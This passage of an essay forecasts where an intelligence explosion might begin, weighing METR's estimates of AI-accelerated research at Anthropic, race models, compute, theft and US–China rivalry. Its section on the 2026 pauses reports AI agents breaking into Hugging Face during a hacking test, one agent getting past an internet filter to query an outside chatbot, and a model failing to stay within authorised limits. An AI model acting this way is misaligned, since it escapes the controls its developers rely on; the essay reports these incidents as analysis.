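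This weakens Anthropic's August statement, though the two estimates are close. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 for one of its models, and that METR's is higher because it also counted models that Anthropic hasn't released. METR warned that the slow period it used for comparison may have been unusually slow, and that tests with clear answers may exaggerate the real improvement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

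A doubled pace is not yet a self-sustaining loop. Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, estimated the strength of the loop in September. Their reasoning goes as follows:

1. Raising a model's score by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes algorithms that are about 15 percent more efficient.
2. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so 15 percent more efficiency has taken about 15 percent more effort.
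3. The loop therefore sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

The actual figure comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high, because people overestimate how much AI helps them, but they also think the return has been rising, which an average over 16 points would hide.

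Dividing 9 by 15 gives the loop a strength of about 0.6, below the threshold of 1. This number plays the same role as *k* in Yudkowsky's uranium pile. A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. If a developer's other inputs keep growing at their old rates, the model implies that a loop of strength *s* eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − *s*), which is 2 for a strength of 0.5 and 2.5 for 0.6. METR's doubling is therefore about what a loop below the threshold would produce, but the early part of an explosion would look the same. If Anthropic's pace levels off at two or three times the old one, the loop is too weak for an explosion, and if the pace keeps climbing without extra chips or people, the loop has probably crossed the threshold.

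Newer surveys may point to a stronger loop. Anthropic's staff said in October that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A doubling would meet the 15 percent threshold if the newer model scored no more than about five points higher. But METR considered these quick polls very weak evidence, and a company doesn't progress 12 times as fast just because its engineers work 12 times as fast.

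Some observers expect the threshold soon. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no major bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding because it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study. For now, progress comes from a moderately strong loop plus rapid growth in chips and staff, so the exponential row of the table fits best. In that row, a six-month lead is useful but doesn't grow.

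### One project or a whole economy?

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a project in this position would leave everyone else behind. Their debate is still the standard source for both views.

Yudkowsky expected a local explosion. He pointed out that the design differences between human and chimpanzee brains are fairly small, yet only humans have been to the Moon, so a few insights about how to build a mind might produce an enormous jump in ability. A machine that found such an insight could rewrite itself, use the improved version to find the next insight, and copy the result onto more computers. It wouldn't need to buy anything from rival projects, and it might be so different from their systems that they couldn't use its discoveries.

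Hanson thought that a capable mind consists mostly of a vast stock of separate skills and facts rather than a small set of master insights. No single team could produce that stock, so he expected teams to specialise, buy from one another and copy what worked, as companies do now. Growth would then spread through the whole economy. He accepted that the economy might come to double in weeks or months, but noted that farming and industry had also sped up growth enormously without giving the first farmers or factory owners control of the world.

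Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed again in 2017, after DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself and within days surpassed the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky saw a simple general method overtaking decades of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson replied that Go has simple rules and needs unusually little content.

The development of language models partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. The models learn from a vast amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. Several developers have also reached similar abilities within months of each other, mostly by gradual steps. But one general design has turned out to cover law, programming and mathematics, and very few companies can afford to build the best models, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

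Neither position considers an explosion that spreads among many projects in one country but not to other countries. This could happen if engineers changed jobs within California while export controls and secrecy kept chips and methods from China. Hanson would then be right about companies, but a prediction that named the United States would still be correct.

Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that someone will build an AI system that is decent at improving AI before anyone builds one that is excellent at it, and that the decent system will already have sped up research. He therefore expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. That would give rivals time to notice and respond. The gradual automation at Anthropic and OpenAI fits this account so far, although the world economy has not accelerated in this way.

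### A decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that whether the first project gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world, depends on how long machines take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes days, two projects are unlikely to be making the transition at once, because rivals in his table of Cold War technologies were usually further apart than that. If it takes decades, several projects probably will be. If it takes months or a few years, either outcome is possible, and most scenarios people now discuss fall in that range.

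Bostrom also asked whether a leader would use such an advantage. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union during its four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb. People tend to avoid gambles that might destroy them, and a government has to worry about disobedient subordinates. He thought a machine might have neither constraint.

Readers discussing KatjaGrace's guide to his book disagreed about whether the United States could have used the bomb to dominate the world. One thought it could have, by bombing Soviet cities in the first year. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that losing a few more cities would not have defeated it. KatjaGrace added that even if the United States could have done it, a small group within the country would have found it hard.

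In the same discussion, Christiano used numbers to support his point that a small group does less than everyone else combined. A team with a budget of a billion dollars could become 10,000 times as productive and still produce only a modest fraction of the world's output. If it became only 1,000 times as productive, it would be smaller than the world's armed forces. A reader suggested that the team could steal what it lacked, but Christiano thought it much more likely that governments would confiscate the assets of a company taking over the economy.

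He made one exception. If the world suddenly discovered that AI research was worth far more than everything else, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it took others by surprise.

Frontier developers now spend many billions a year, so the multiple they would need is lower than it was in 2014, but they are still tiny compared with the Chinese state. The ratio of 2.8 from the exponential example compares one developer with another. A country whose AI researchers are 2.8 times as productive as a rival's cannot disarm a nuclear-armed rival through that advantage alone.

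The lead would matter more if research in general sped up too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts a century of progress in a decade. At that pace, six months would contain five years of ordinary progress, a little longer than the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted. But the paper predicts less acceleration in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, and new weapons also need factories. The leading developer might have excellent designs but no time to build anything before the follower had similar ones.

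So a lead of months seems unlikely to be decisive unless growth becomes hyperbolic and stays that way for most of the explosion. That could happen, but current evidence doesn't show that it has begun.

### How a follower keeps up

A follower can usually repeat the leader's work faster than the leader did it. It knows that the goal is reachable, can skip some of the failed experiments, and may be able to hire people who did the original work. This is the fast-follower argument, and Anthropic takes it seriously. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, defended the cuts to METR's report by saying that publishing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

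A leak hurts the leader more the further the explosion has gone. If leaked methods cut the lag from six months to two, the leader's advantage falls from a factor of 2.8 to 1.4 in the exponential example. In the hyperbolic case with a month to go, it falls from 7 to 3. Leaders would therefore have a growing incentive to stop publishing, restrict travel and keep their best models for internal use. Ord guesses that a secret would last two months to two years before leaking, a range that runs from too short to help the leader to long enough to outlast the explosion.

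Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is a quicker way to catch up than learning the methods. A thief who took an automated AI researcher would immediately have the leader's best system. But the leader would keep improving its own, and the thief would also need chips. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so if each country used all of it to run the same model, China would have about one copy for every seven American ones. That is a bigger handicap than a six-month lag in the exponential example.

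When a developer publishes a model's weights, every region can get them without stealing them. At present this mostly helps Americans, who can run and study Chinese models such as Kimi and GLM, while Chinese companies have to learn about Claude, whose weights are unpublished, from its answers. If a developer set off an intelligence explosion and kept publishing its weights, a region could keep the others out only if it controlled the chips.

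AI research needs compute to run experiments, so how much chips matter depends on whether more researchers can make up for having fewer of them. If progress depends equally on both, growing with the square root of each, a hundred times as many AI researchers on the same chips would achieve only ten times as much. If researchers and chips can't replace each other at all, the extra researchers would add nothing. Cunningham and colleagues report that the main attempt to measure this was inconclusive. OpenAI says that compute already limits its research and may do so more as other bottlenecks disappear.

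If compute tightly limits progress, one project would be less likely to pull far ahead suddenly, because each round of self-improvement would have to wait for more chips. An intelligence explosion would also be more likely to start in the United States, which has most of the chips, and a follower with good ideas but little hardware could not overtake. If compute matters less than people think, self-improvement could run much faster on existing machines, and a Chinese developer that found the right idea first could start an explosion with the hardware it already has.

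## What could cost the United States its lead, and would racing protect it?

The United States could also lose its lead without any discovery in China. Spies could copy an American model, a war could cut off the supply of chips, or new data centres could wait years for electricity. American developers could slow down on purpose, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

### Stolen models

Stealing a model's weights would close the gap at once. But if the thief could only run the model while its developers kept improving their own version, a seven-month lag would return within seven months.

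Theft would matter far more if the stolen model could do AI research without help. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that China could use such a model to launch its own intelligence explosion. He thought a government willing to take fewer precautions might even get through it first.

Aschenbrenner also worried about stolen methods. He thought someone could explain the essentials of a new training recipe in an hour-long call, and that Chinese engineers already had the practical experience to use it. In June 2024 he feared that American developers would leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months unless they tightened their security. Chinese models did get closer to American ones in those two years, but that doesn't show he was right, because distillation and China's own research could explain it.

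The publicly known leaks are less serious. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a 2023 breach at OpenAI that exposed details of its AI development, and the leak of Meta's LLaMA model the same year. These cases show that secrets get out, but not that a foreign government has obtained a leading closed model.

Better security has drawbacks. Katzke and Futerman note in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that cutting a project off from the internet and watching its staff closely would be expensive and might drive away talented people. Gathering the work in a few guarded sites would also make it easier to destroy in one attack.

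### A war over Taiwan

Aschenbrenner compared the concentration of chip-making in Taiwan to having most of the world's uranium in Berlin in 1960. Rough arithmetic suggests that a war in Taiwan would not put China ahead soon.

According to figures from Epoch AI and Stanford, the United States has the equivalent of about 12 million H100s and China about 2 million. Suppose a war stopped all shipments of advanced chips to both countries, and Huawei kept producing at its expected 2026 rate of 880,000 H100-equivalents a year. China would need nearly 12 years to catch up, or about three if Huawei doubled its output every year. It could take longer, since Huawei has relied on foreign memory chips that a war might also cut off.

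The larger effect would be on when a singularity begins. At the recent rate of growth in AI compute, a two-year stoppage would leave American developers with less than a tenth of the compute they had expected. If an intelligence explosion needs that much more compute, it would come later, and today's lead would be a weaker guide to who will be ahead by then. A war could therefore weaken the forecast of American leadership even if China gained no chips.

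### Waiting for electricity

*Situational Awareness* predicted that power, more than chips, would limit the largest AI data centres. It estimated that a future trillion-dollar site would need 100 gigawatts, which is more than three times what all the world's AI data centres could draw at the end of 2025. China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. American projects could spend years in environmental reviews and permit applications.

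So far, China's shortage of chips has mattered more than America's shortage of power. But American delays would quickly shrink the lead. If American compute stopped growing while China's kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the sevenfold American advantage would fall to about 3.9-fold after six months and 2.1-fold after a year. China would catch up after about 20 months.

Construction is very unlikely to stop altogether, because developers can build where power is available or generate their own. They can also build abroad, which protects the supply of compute but puts the machines within reach of another government. Slow approvals are therefore likely to shrink the lead gradually, which would give Washington time to respond.

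### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a hacking test. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

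On 20 September, an agent in another OpenAI training run got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI responded by pausing all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. A few days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

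A two-week pause would cut a seven-month lead only slightly, to about six and a half months, even if every American developer stopped. With a standard deviation of 12 months, the leader's chance of starting an explosion first would fall from 72 to 71 percent. OpenAI's September pause could shorten the lead more, because the company said it would resume only when it was confident in its new safeguards.

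There is little sign that Chinese developers gained ground. The American lead depends on whichever American company is ahead, so when OpenAI stopped, Anthropic and Google could carry on. In October, after Anthropic had announced its own pause, METR found that Anthropic had doubled its pace, and models from Anthropic and Google still led the Artificial Analysis index in late November. Models that Chinese developers release in early 2027 will be a better test, since the developers will have had more time to take advantage of the pauses.

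Shelving a model may even help the United States, because Chinese developers can't distil a model they can't access, while OpenAI keeps what it learned by building it. But the model would have to be safe enough to use inside the company, and OpenAI's pause suggests that this was in doubt.

### Is China trying to be first?

How much of its lead the United States would lose by pausing also depends on how hard China is trying to build AGI. The Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either "general-purpose AI" or AGI, so the same policy can sound modest or very ambitious depending on the translation. In the ChinaTalk newsletter article *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian says readers could safely take the phrase to mean general-purpose AI when Beijing used it in 2017. She thinks this reading no longer works for the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which calls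 for exploring pathways to AGI and, separately, for developing general-purpose large models alongside models for particular industries.

The distinction is good evidence that by "AGI" Beijing now means something more than large models. It is weaker evidence of a race, because the plan only asks people to "explore" AGI and leaves it out of the executive summary. Qian describes Beijing as curious about AGI but not yet convinced by it, and says that officials care more about using AI in the economy. However, they have heard the case for going further from the computer scientist Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, in April 2025. In his view, an AGI would have to sense and respond to its physical and social surroundings, as well as process data.

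The term "AGI" has also become a fashionable label. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* examined a Chinese site called "Way to AGI" that had attracted more than two million visitors. The site recommended 129 foreign sources, only three of which focused explicitly on AGI, and much of its content taught people how to make money from simple chatbots.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't see China racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and nothing in China's public behaviour that looks like an attempt to build it before the United States does. They also doubt that the US government is consistently racing, since it has repeatedly loosened its own controls on chips.

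China has slowed its developers too. In 2023 it began to require security assessments for AI that generates text and images, and Abiri reports that Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, waited about six months for approval. That is a long delay in this competition, and it suggests that the government was not trying to win at any cost.

The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, however, openly say they want to build AGI, and many Chinese researchers hope to get there through self-improvement. The loop they have in mind often differs from the one Americans describe. A robot, or another machine with a body, would act in the world and use what it learned to improve its own model. Zhang Bo, an AI pioneer at Tsinghua University, expects AI to learn first by talking with people, then by acting in virtual worlds and finally in the physical one.

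Qian expects this loop to close much more slowly than a software-only loop. If AI needs a body to reach human level, American developers may be speeding up a loop that will stall, and China's factories and robots would become a large advantage. If it doesn't, the Chinese researchers who insist on robots are losing time. The United States has chips and China has factories, so each country's theory also suits its resources, which is a reason to be a little suspicious of both.

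Some Chinese groups are working on the same kind of loop as American labs without calling it that. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute claimed in September 2025 that its system had found more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 percent of its newly committed code, about the share that Anthropic later reported for itself. We can't infer much about the pace of progress from either claim, but Qian is right that a company can automate its research without announcing a race to AGI.

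An intelligence explosion could start at a Chinese company that mainly wanted to cut its programming costs. Beijing's intentions matter most for how resources are allocated. If the government wanted China to be first, it could pool the country's scattered chips and give them to one developer, but there is little public sign so far that it has done so.

### The case for staying ahead

*Situational Awareness* made the best-known case for racing. Aschenbrenner assumed that China would eventually make an all-out effort, and argued that the democracies had to reach superintelligence first. He pointed out that in the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because an intelligence explosion might pack decades of military research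 into a few years. He thought such a lead could let one side destroy the other's nuclear weapons before they were fired. He also warned that a dictator with superintelligence could police his own people so thoroughly that nobody could ever remove him.

His second argument was about safety. People may need to pause in the middle of an intelligence explosion, perhaps for six months, to make sure they can control what they are building. A country with a two-year lead could pause that long and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would probably press on for fear of losing.

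The bell-curve model from the previous section shows how much the size of the lead matters. The figures are based on the assumptions that the standard deviation is 12 months and the follower doesn't slow down.

| American lead | Chance of starting first | Chance after a six-month safety delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 57% | 37% |
| 7 months | 72% | 53% |
| 24 months | 98% | 93% |

The bottom row supports Aschenbrenner's argument, but Epoch AI estimates that the American lead never exceeded fourteen months between 2023 and 2025. With the present lead, a six-month delay would leave the two sides with nearly even odds, so the United States would have to lengthen its lead considerably before using it as he proposes.

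Aschenbrenner had little faith in a treaty, because either side could break it and be far ahead before the other reacted. He wanted the United States to get clearly ahead and then offer China a deal. The United States would share the benefits of superintelligence and not interfere with China's government, and China would accept American safety rules.

Rendall and colleagues doubt several steps of this plan. China might attack before the United States had won, and an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator in Washington as easily as one in Beijing. They also see little evidence that the Trump administration would use a lead to improve safety. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly answer this last doubt by showing that companies will sometimes give up time for safety, but those pauses lasted weeks, and giving up six months would be much harder.

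### Does racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing from its supporters' own assumptions: that the first country with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If so, China's government would also see the advantage, and would view an American project close to success as a threat to its existence. A limited attack on data centres, by hacking or with conventional weapons, might look less dangerous to it than waiting.

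They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- China hasn't noticed what superintelligence would mean, in which case there is no race to win.
- The United States hides its project, which is very hard for something that uses so much electricity and so many chips.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning, in which case the race is too close to leave any time for safety.

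They also argue that gaining an advantage over every other military requires extremely fast progress, and that the machines would be hardest to control when progress is that fast. Even if people kept control of the machines, the few in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country.

The danger of an attack may be smaller than this suggests. Rendall and colleagues note that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that a country would hesitate to bomb a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless computers. They think an attack would become more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. The argument also doesn't apply to people who want an American lead for ordinary commercial reasons and don't expect it to bring military domination.

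Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. They illustrate it with invented payoffs. If both countries hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth

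2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*.

Holding back is better whenever *q* is above one ninth, so on these numbers a government should hold back even if it is 88 percent sure that its rival will race. But if winning alone were worth 9, it should hold back only if it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same, and if winning alone were worth more than 10, racing would always be better. The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is therefore about how good or bad winning would be. He thinks victory would protect freedom, while they think it would probably bring war, loss of control or tyranny at home.

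In a trust dilemma, each side also needs a way to check that the other is keeping its word. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. This looks like their weakest claim, because OpenAI and Anthropic are automating their research with the same kind of models they sell to customers.

### How long does a lead last?

Abiri argues that governments that relax safety rules to win are wrong to count on a lasting lead, because leads in AI disappear within months. During 2024 the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on a mathematics test. He attributes this to falling costs, open publication and researchers who take what they know to their next job.

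Those figures overstate the convergence, because two models will score similarly on any test that is easy for both. Since then, Chinese developers have stayed several months behind on harder measures. Abiri is right that rivals soon match any particular American model, but American developers have usually released a better one by then, so their lead can last for years.

This distinction weakens his case as a forecast more than as advice. Whoever is ahead when an intelligence explosion starts will start it, even if their latest advance is only weeks old. But a government that permanently gives up safety rules to gain a few months is still making a bad trade, unless the explosion turns out to start during those months.

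### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out mathematically how a lead affects safety. Their model has these parts:

- There are *n* teams, each with a capability *c* drawn at random between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
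- The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. It succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Enmity, *e*, measures how much the teams mind losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can raise its safety until the two are equal:

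*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), so *s* = Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

| Lead (Δ) | Chance of disaster when *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster when *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% |

A larger lead makes the leader more careful, as Aschenbrenner argued. But halving the enmity between rivals improves safety as much as doubling the lead. If a country increased its lead by half through measures that also increased enmity by half, it would be no safer than before.

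More competitors increase the risk of disaster. If μ and *e* are both 1 and everyone's capabilities are public, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Knowing more about capabilities can also increase the risk. If none of the teams knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance with two teams falls to 50 percent. Published rankings of AI models may therefore encourage risk-taking, even though they also help people monitor it.

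These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can convert Δ into months. The model also assumes that every team knows exactly how much danger it is accepting. A real developer that thinks its AI is safe has no reason to use its lead to take precautions, however long the lead is. The model further assumes that the most capable team always wins, but a real team that is behind might risk taking fewer precautions and finish first.

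### When a forecast changes the result

A forecast that America will lead can help make itself true, because investors and researchers like to join the expected winner. It can also make Americans complacent. A government that thinks its lead is secure may see little harm in selling advanced chips to China or leaving its laboratories poorly guarded. In 2024 Aschenbrenner compared dismissing China to dismissing Google when ChatGPT appeared, and Google's models have since been among the best.

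Fear of losing the lead to China can do as much damage. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues warn that if Americans keep insisting a race is under way, China may decide it has to join one.

The trust dilemma shows how this could happen. In the version where winning alone is worth 9, a government should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If American speeches and plans lowered Beijing's estimate of the chance that the United States would hold back from 60 percent to 40, China's best choice would switch from holding back to racing, even though the technology had not changed.

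The main reason to doubt that racing would protect the American lead is that it might persuade Beijing to pool China's limited supply of chips. American developers now compete with Chinese companies that divide those chips among themselves and answer to a government with other priorities. An open race might gain the United States a few months through faster permits and better security, but neither requires a race, so the country could get most of the benefit without provoking Beijing.

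## Is a civilisation the right thing to make predictions about?

The American and Chinese governments can each decide whether to race, but nobody is in charge of the West to make that decision for it. People can still make forecasts about the West, as they do about the weather and other things nobody controls. But a forecast could instead name a state, a company, or an international network of researchers and suppliers. An American company leads at the moment, so the West, the United States and that company all seem to fit. If the lead changes hands, a forecast about one of them could be right while a forecast about another is wrong.

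### Four candidates, three shocks

The table covers three cases: a leading American laboratory moves abroad, its key researchers emigrate, or the US government halts the training of new frontier models. For each case, it gives the prediction that follows if a given candidate holds the lead.

| What holds the lead | A laboratory moves abroad | Key researchers emigrate | One government halts training |
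|---|---|---|---|
| A civilisation | The lead survives if the new home is Western and fades if it isn't | They do as well in another Western country, and worse elsewhere | Another Western country takes over |
| A state | The new host gains what the old one loses | The country that attracts them gains | The strongest rival state takes over |
| A company | The same company leads from a new address | The lead follows them to their new employer | The company trains elsewhere, or a company beyond that government's reach overtakes it |
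| A network | Very little changes | Very little changes, because they keep sharing ideas | Work continues elsewhere, perhaps more slowly |

No leading frontier developer seems to have moved its headquarters to another country, so the evidence on moves comes from smaller cases. Manus left China for Singapore, but the Chinese government still investigated its sale to Meta. This case best supports making predictions about states, as long as we recognise that a state's power can extend beyond its borders. When Google bought DeepMind, control passed to California while the researchers kept working in London. That is consistent with making predictions about companies, networks or civilisations.

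After the discovery of fission in Berlin, as Ferguson (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the Austrian-born physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it, and the Hungarian Leó Szilárd saw that a chain reaction might be possible. This looks like the work of a network, but only a state could pay for a bomb, and the lead went to countries that had taken in Germany's refugees. Someone who predicted in 1938 that the West would build the first atomic bomb would have been right, but the prediction would not have helped anyone work out whether Hitler or Roosevelt would have it.

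Nearly half of the top AI researchers counted in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China, yet American developers led the field. Where researchers work therefore seems to matter more than where they grew up. This counts against the view that a Western upbringing is what matters, but it fits a milder view that Western institutions help researchers do their best work, wherever they come from.

No government is known to have halted frontier training. The closest case is the American export controls on chips, which have slowed every developer in another country at once. Companies have halted some of their own training. When OpenAI did so in 2026, Anthropic and Google continued theirs, and the lead stayed in the United States.

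The choice of what to make predictions about matters most if the United States really halts AI development. If the lead belongs to a civilisation, it should pass to somewhere like Britain, France or Canada. Going by the measured rankings, it would pass to China, whose best models are ahead of Europe's. The West would keep the lead only if American laboratories could move to London or Toronto with their models and find enough chips there, and a government serious about stopping them would probably block that too.

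So the state is the best unit for prediction. The leading company changes too often, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each held the lead while the leading country stayed the same. Similarly, the Metaculus forecast of who will develop the first AGI put every company below an even chance, but the American companies together at about three in four. Widening the prediction from the United States to the West, which includes it, can only raise the probability, but not by much because European developers are so far behind.

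### The case for the longer-lived unit

The best argument for making predictions about civilisations is that they tend to outlast companies and governments. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, whereas Oxford was already teaching students in the twelfth century. The United States, Australia and most of Canada inherited English common law, which is older than any of their governments. NATO has outlasted every government that signed its founding treaty in 1949. If an intelligence explosion is eighty years away, there is a fair chance that none of today's leading companies will exist by then. The United States may also have lost its lead by that time, as Britain did, but the West will probably still exist in some form.

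The shared inheritance could also make it more likely that a lead lost by one Western country passes to another. Britain and the United States shared a language and much of their law, and British scientists handed over their work on the atomic bomb when their own country couldn't afford to build one. A forecaster in 1900 who said that the West would lead the coming century would have been right, even though Britain lost its lead to the United States.

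This durability is a good reason to prefer the larger unit for forecasts over a century, but a weaker reason to expect the West to lead. Oxford survived, yet Britain still lost its industrial lead. China also has a written language, a scholarly tradition and a habit of central government that have outlasted many dynasties, so the argument from durability supports both sides. A forecast is also more likely to be right if it names a larger region, and in 1900 "the northern hemisphere" would have been an even safer prediction than "the West".

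### Members that don't act together

People also disagree about the West's borders, and conditions vary so much within them that California and Bavaria get very different results. Forecasts face a more serious problem because a civilisation doesn't pool its resources. A state can tax, subsidise, ban exports and redirect chips, but Western governments have to persuade one another to act together, and the countries that cooperate aren't always Western.

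In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan joined the United States in restricting sales of chip-making machines to China. Huntington, who expected countries to side with others of the same civilisation, put the Netherlands in the West and treated Japan as a civilisation of its own. Both countries are American allies with companies that make essential chip-making machines. In *On the Recurrence of Neoreactionaries* (2025), the Hong Kong philosopher Yuk Hui describes states as grouping around the production of advanced chips, much as they grouped around nuclear arms in the Cold War.

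Even those alliances may not hold. Ferguson doubts that the United States could rely on the Dutch company ASML to enforce American sanctions if China gained control of TSMC, because transatlantic relations are in such disarray. He also quotes the White House's legislative framework of March 2026, which refers to a national strategy of "global AI dominance". Europeans may not count American dominance as a victory of their own.

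Ferguson had earlier credited the rise of the West to its six "killer apps", but the West as a whole isn't a contender in either of the two AI races he sees in 2026. One is between about five companies (perhaps only two, at most a dozen), and the other is between the United States and China. He counts just one European AI company, Mistral, and thinks the United States will probably reach AGI before China does.

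Ferguson separates the race between companies from the race between the United States and China partly because they need different remedies. He wants the companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more powerful models to the public, and the two governments to negotiate arms control. But a move in one race can change the other. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Ferguson regards as a threat to its American rivals, but he thinks it matters far more that the United States would have such a model at least six months before China. He fears that Beijing, feeling exposed, might try to gain control of TSMC, perhaps without an invasion, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports.

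His comparison of the companies to Mafia families is colourful and a little unfair, and a binding agreement between them would need the government enforcement that he says is missing. But his distinction between the race among superpowers and the race among companies is very useful for predicting where a singularity would begin, because the first decides the country and the second decides the building.

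### Where the idea came from

Vinge, Good and Kurzweil all wrote in English, and several critics think their idea has an older Western source. *About the “Singularity”* (Kenyon Review, 2013) argues that Kurzweil had put humanity in the place of the God of the Near Eastern religions. The essay describes him as the prophet of a future in which people create an all-knowing being, its intelligence spreads through the universe, and death disappears. It contrasts this with Hinduism and Buddhism, in which a person's mind and memories don't survive from one life to the next.

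Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec expect a period of upheaval followed by a paradise. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* traces this sequence to Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world.

The general form of this argument goes back to the philosopher Karl Löwith, who held in 1949 that modern theories of history are secular versions of Christian expectations of the end times. Hans Blumenberg replied in the 1960s that modern ideas have a significance that their religious origins can't explain away. Hui (2023), in *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, recounts this dispute and adds that linking the singularity to theology doesn't help us understand AI or its future. He still considers the singularity a harmful myth when people present it as imminent.

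The religious reading may well be right about Kurzweil. It applies less to Good, who promised nobody immortality and argued only that a clever enough machine could design machines. It is no evidence about where a singularity would begin. Georges Lemaître, a Belgian Catholic priest, proposed in 1931 that the universe had begun as a "primeval atom", and some physicists suspected him of importing the Creation into science. Even if he had, his religion and nationality would not be evidence about where the universe began.

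Belief could indirectly affect where a singularity begins if the only people who wanted to build such machines were those raised with Christian expectations. That might have been plausible when the enthusiasts were a few hundred English speakers, but it is hard to defend now that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai say they are trying to build AGI.

### Nick Land's China

The idea has also had a Chinese setting since 1994, when the British philosopher Nick Land wrote "Meltdown". It opens with the Earth captured by "a technocapital singularity", according to *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, a magazine profile reposted by Kritik Bakış. "Meltdown" also contains Land's most famous line, "Neo-China arrives from the future." Land taught at the University of Warwick, where he was a central figure in the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group that mixed philosophy with science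 fiction and electronic music. He later moved to Shanghai.

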